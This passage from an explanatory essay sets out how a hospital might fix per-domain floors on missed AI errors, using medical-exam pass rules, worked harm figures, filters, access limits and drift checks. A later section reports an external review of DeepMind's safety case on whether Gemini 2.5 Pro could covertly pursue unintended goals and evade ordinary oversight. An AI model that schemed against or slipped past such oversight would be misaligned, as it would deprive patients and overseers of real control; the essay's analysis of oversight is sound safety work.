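where Fⱼ is the highest acceptable miss rate in domain j. A floor is a minimum standard of oversight, so a floor of catching 70% of errors means that Fⱼ is 30%. A third rule sets floors only in the dangerous domains and applies a risk-weighted total to the rest.

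Requiring a minimum score in every domain can be very strict. *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence* tested 13 surgical trainees at eight stations. Nine reached the overall pass mark. All nine would still have passed if the examiners had also required a pass at half the stations, but only one trainee passed all eight.

Many medical schools therefore require a minimum total and a minimum number of stations passed. *Conjunctive standards in OSCEs* (Homer and Russell, 2021) reports that examiners usually justify the second requirement as a way to limit how much strong stations can make up for weak ones. It suggests that examiners also want the requirement because they don't fully trust their own exam. A checklist can miss important aspects of how a candidate treats a patient, and the final stations may not test everything the examiners planned.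 The second requirement is a safeguard against such flaws. A floor for drug doses can serve the same purpose for a hospital that doesn't trust its harm figures, because the floor would still apply if someone had set the harm of a wrong dose far too low.

Homer and Russell also find weaknesses in these rules. Some exams have a "killer station" that every candidate must pass, which is hard to defend because a single station's result is unreliable. A fixed requirement, such as passing 11 of 16 stations, ignores changes in the exam's difficulty from year to year. The hospital would have the same problem if this year's planted errors were easier to spot than last year's.

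### What happens when the rule changes

The UK's clinical exam for general practitioners (GPs) switched to a total score in 2010. From 2007, the Royal College of General Practitioners had based the result on how many simulated consultations, or cases, a candidate passed. According to Pulse, a magazine for GPs, candidates needed eight passes under the old rule. Under the new one, 13 cases contributed equally to a total. The old rule didn't set a floor for every case, but it limited how much an excellent result in one case could help a candidate who had failed several others.

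Iacobucci reported that the pass rate fell from 81% to 46% in a year after the college let strong cases make up for weak ones, although that change might have been expected to help more candidates pass. The college blamed an unusually weak group of candidates. It had also changed how it set the pass mark, which now depended on the scores of candidates whom examiners rated as borderline. According to Pulse, the college had modelled a 10% fall in the pass rate before the change, so it probably did not expect such a large drop.

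The fall can't be attributed to compensation alone, but it shows that how strict the threshold is can matter more than the form of the rule. A hospital could likewise use a total score and still refuse nearly every system by setting T low enough.

The pass rates don't show how many decisions were wrong. If many weak candidates passed under the old rule, the lower rate could be an improvement. One reason the RCGP gave was that the mix of cases varied from day to day, which could unfairly disadvantage some candidates. It also found that most of the error in the scores came from particular candidates doing better or worse on particular cases, and little from differences between examiners. This variation is a nuisance for an examiner who must give one overall result, but a hospital can use similar variation in an AI's performance to decide which kinds of work to let it do.

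Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015), in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, estimated wrong decisions under a conjunctive rule. They studied 147 medical students in Heidelberg who had to pass two written exams and a practical clinical exam (OSCE). Each part was fairly reliable, with a coefficient above 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the agreement between the combined result and whether students truly met the standard was only 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Who truly met the standard can't be observed directly, so the researchers estimated it with a statistical model. They note that low failure rates contribute to results like this, and only seven students had failed any part.

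Students could also retake each part twice. Möltner and colleagues estimated that, if students learned nothing between attempts, only about half of those below the standard would fail overall. If someone had, say, a 20% chance of passing a test by luck, their chance of passing at least once in three attempts would be 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%. Similarly, a hospital that kept retesting its staff until they met the floor would approve oversight that was too weak.

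Total scores tend to be more reliable because they draw on more questions. However, *Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals* notes that healthcare educators often strongly believe students should have to pass each paper. These positions are compatible because a total can measure average ability more reliably and still fail to protect patients from a doctor who is dangerous at one task.

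PACES, the UK's clinical exam for hospital physicians, sets both a minimum for each skill and a minimum overall score. Since 2009, candidates have had to pass each of seven skills, according to *Cross-comparison of MRCGP & MRCP(UK) in a database linkage study*. A review group at MRCP(UK), which runs the exam, recommended raising the pass mark for physical examination from 14 to 16 and the pass marks for communication, diagnosis and clinical judgement by one each. Examiners can thus tighten one standard without changing the others. Only 44% of candidates passed the exam in late 2016, according to MRCP(UK)'s *Chair's letter* (2017).

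### The three rules applied to the hospital

Suppose the director first tries a total score and will accept a use-weighted average miss rate of up to 15%. The hospital's average without the tool is 14.5%, so the director would approve the system for everything, including doses. If the director instead required staff to catch at least 75% of errors in every domain, they would reject the whole system, because staff catch only 70% in software and 20% in doses. This would rule out letters and bills too, even though staff check those well enough.

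The third rule allows a more useful answer. The director must choose which domains need a floor, and doses are the obvious candidate because a wrong dose can kill. Automotive engineers judge how critical a hazard is by its severity, how often people are exposed to it and how easily someone can control it. The same criteria could help the director decide whether other domains need a floor.

Current practice offers a starting point for the floor itself. In the earlier example, dosing errors by the hospital's own doctors do 60 units of harm per 1,000 cases after checking. The AI would make 0.2 dose errors in the same number of cases, each doing 1,000 units of harm if nobody catches it. For its errors to do no more harm than the doctors' errors do now, the miss rate can be at most

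60 / (0.2 × 1,000) = 30%

Staff would therefore have to catch at least 70% of the AI's dose errors. They catch 20%, so the AI is not yet allowed to recommend doses. The director could also ask for a higher floor, since matching current practice brings patients no benefit.

For the other three domains, the director sets a limit of 20 units of harm per 1,000 cases. When the assistance tool is used only for letters and bills, the harm in these domains totals 24.9 units, 21.6 of them from software. The director therefore adds a second reviewer for software changes. If that person catches half of the errors the first reviewer misses, the miss rate falls from 30% to 15% and the total harm falls to 14.1 units.

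| Domain | Decision | Uncaught harm per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | Release with the tool, except letters about medicines | 0.3 |
| Billing | Release with the tool | 3.0 |
| Scheduling software | Release with a second reviewer | 10.8 |
| Drug doses | No use until staff meet the floor | 0 from the AI |

Letters about medicines are an exception because staff missed 67% of the errors in the subset described earlier. Those letters alone could cause about 47 units of harm, more than twice the limit for all three domains. The hospital has to set a separate floor for them or keep writing them without the AI.

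A second reviewer with the same 30% miss rate would reduce the combined miss rate to 9% if the two missed errors independently. A combined rate of 15% is a more cautious assumption, because colleagues with similar training are likely to overlook some of the same faults. The hospital should test the pair together before it relies on either figure. It also has to find time for the second reviewer without taking it from another domain.

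The test for the dose floor must be large enough to avoid the problem with killer stations. Suppose the director wants less than a 5% chance of approving staff who truly miss 30% of dose errors. With 40 planted errors, staff could miss no more than 6, and a good team that truly misses only 15% would fail 39% of the time. With 100 planted errors, the limit would be 22, and the same team would fail only 2% of the time. An exam can't easily give every candidate 100 stations on one skill, but a hospital can concentrate its tests on the domain where a wrong decision would do the most harm.

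These figures also show why the director shouldn't set strict floors in every domain. A good team that truly misses 15% of errors in each of the four domains would pass the 40-error test in all of them only 14% of the time. With 100 errors per domain, it would pass all four about 91% of the time, but the hospital would have to prepare 400 planted errors. Retesting makes a weak team more likely to pass. A team that truly misses 30% has about a 5% chance of passing the 100-error test on a single attempt, but 14% of passing at least once in three. The director should allow a new attempt only after something has changed, such as the training or the way the pharmacists work, and should count the earlier results too.

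A floor also makes a miss rate of 29% acceptable and one of 31% unacceptable, although the difference in harm is small. This sharp cutoff is still useful because it prevents a manager from arguing that excellent letters make up for slightly worse doses each year. Once staff meet the floor, the director can make deployment more gradual by starting with a small number of doses and having a second person recheck each one.

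### Whether the limits hold in a general-purpose model

The director's decision assumes that an AI approved for letters will be used only for letters. Developers of automated vehicles make a similar assumption when they define an operational design domain, the conditions in which a vehicle is designed to drive itself. These may be limited to certain roads, speeds and weather. The vehicle can check its position against a map and detect heavy rain, so engineers can design it to stop or hand over control when it leaves those conditions.

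It is harder to notice when use of the AI goes beyond drafting letters. A nurse could ask the AI to draft a letter and then, in the same conversation, ask how much of a drug the patient should take. The AI would probably answer, because a general-purpose model that can write about medicines can also suggest a dose. The hospital's approval limits what staff may do with the model but doesn't remove any of its abilities.

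Developers can try to remove an ability during training, but some of it may remain. A model trained without material about cyberattacks might still be able to hack, because hacking draws on general programming skill, which the developer wants to keep. Similarly, dosing draws on medical knowledge that the AI needs to write accurate letters.

Limiting what the AI can reach is easier. The hospital could deny it access to the prescribing system, so that a dose it suggests becomes a prescription only if a person enters it. Someone could still copy a dose from a conversation, and the hospital would have to check for this in its records of how staff use the AI.

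A filter could also stop requests for letters about medicines, although some would get through. If the filter let through one in ten of them and staff went on missing 67% of the errors, those letters would add nearly 5 units of harm. The total for the three released domains would rise from 14.1 to about 18.8, just under the limit of 20. If one in five got through, the total would be about 23.5, which is over the limit. The hospital therefore needs to test the filter as much as it tests the staff.

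### What authorities and reviewers ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. As Gaube and colleagues explain, the aim is to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Article 14 doesn't set a maximum miss rate, so an organisation still has to decide how much checking is enough.

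Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real power to do so. A pharmacist who must sign 60 doses a day but has time to check 20 is in this position. A miss rate doesn't directly measure the power to intervene, so the hospital should also test whether a pharmacist who objects to a dose can stop it from reaching the patient.

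In May 2026, researchers, officials and AI developers met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The resulting consensus report had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and came with a companion report on AI agents, systems that act rather than only answer questions. The companion report lists ten principles for managing agents, including human oversight and least privilege. Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires, as when the hospital decided to keep the AI out of the prescribing system.

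The contributors also observed that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, including in safety tests, so people may struggle to understand and verify the oversight. They called for research on how to verify it. A human signature at the end of an automated checking process is therefore weak evidence for a gap profile, and someone has to measure how many errors the whole process misses.

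A review of a safety case from Google DeepMind shows how easily people can take human oversight for granted. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind's addressed the danger that Gemini 2.5 Pro might secretly pursue goals its developers didn't intend. The company argued that the model could do severe harm this way only if it matched the most skilled people at stealth and understood its own situation well enough. DeepMind's tests suggested that the model didn't meet both conditions.

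The argument about stealth depended on the premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), a three-month review by six reviewers, found no formal analysis, worked examples or data to support that premise. DeepMind had offered a short argument that oversight of its employees had historically stopped all but the most skilled from sabotaging the company. The reviewers considered this an intuitive analogy.

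They also gave two counterexamples in which the damage didn't require stealth, because ordinary controls failed to stop a single bad change. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after faulty software sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

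The CrowdStrike example is the better of the two. The reviewers defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths, with an alternative threshold of thousands of casualties, and Knight Capital's losses were well below $1 billion. Both cases were accidents, so they don't show how often deliberate sabotage would succeed. But they do cast doubt on the claim, which DeepMind's argument relied on, that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm.

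The reviewers also asked for a fuller description of what the safety case covered. It applied to "internal deployment", but didn't specify which of Google's roughly 185,000 employees would use the model, for what work, or under what oversight. It was unclear whether the case covered the model alone or also the tools and safeguards around it. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to approve the model or had written it only as research.

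The hospital's approval should include the details that the reviewers found missing. It should name the version of the model, the tools it can use, the staff who check its work and the tasks they check. Without these, nobody could tell later whether the measured miss rates still applied.

### When to measure again

The reviewers asked DeepMind to explain how long its safety case would remain valid and what observed behaviour would invalidate it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card, a summary of its abilities and tests, describes alert thresholds with a safety margin. If a model stays below a threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next scheduled test won't become dangerous either. The reviewers pointed out that developers deliberately improve some of the abilities that could undermine the safety case, because they also make AI products more useful. A fixed testing schedule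 could therefore be too slow.

A new model is the clearest reason to repeat the hospital's tests in every domain. It may make fewer errors but different ones, and staff who have learned to spot the old errors may miss the new ones. This problem is hard to see in the average, as the switch from Sonnet to Gemini showed. Suppliers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so the hospital's contract should require them to announce every update.

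New users could also change the miss rates. If the AI starts writing letters for a children's ward, both the work and the people who check it will differ from those in the original test. Inexperienced staff or a move to night shifts could have the same effect. If the number of cases rises, the hospital should at least check that staff still have time to review them all.

When an assistance tool is new or has changed, the hospital should run the tests described earlier, with and without the tool, in each domain where staff will use it. A tool that helped with ordinary letters may not help with letters about medicines.

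Some changes have no obvious date. Gaube and colleagues mention model drift, in which an AI's performance worsens over time. They distinguish the person who checks each result from those who watch for patterns over days or weeks. For a similar reason, Chan and colleagues recommend reading several measures together. If a company starts using AI for more high-stakes decisions while reviewers find more defects in the AI's work, the combination is more worrying than either change alone.

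The hospital could watch for gradual changes by planting 20 errors in its scheduling software every month, in a test copy that can't affect patients. With a true miss rate of 15%, the two reviewers would miss about three. Suppose the director orders a full retest whenever they miss seven or more. If their miss rate had risen to 30%, this rule would detect the change 39% of the time in any one month and 78% of the time within three months. It would also cause a false alarm in about 23% of years when nothing had changed. Planting more errors would improve the detection and false alarm rates but take more staff time.

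The director should decide in advance what happens while a retest is under way. If the test of software reviewers raises an alarm, programmers can go back to making the changes themselves until the reviewers pass again, while the AI continues to write letters and prepare bills. But a new model makes the existing results out of date in all the released domains, so the hospital should keep using the old model until it has tested the new one.
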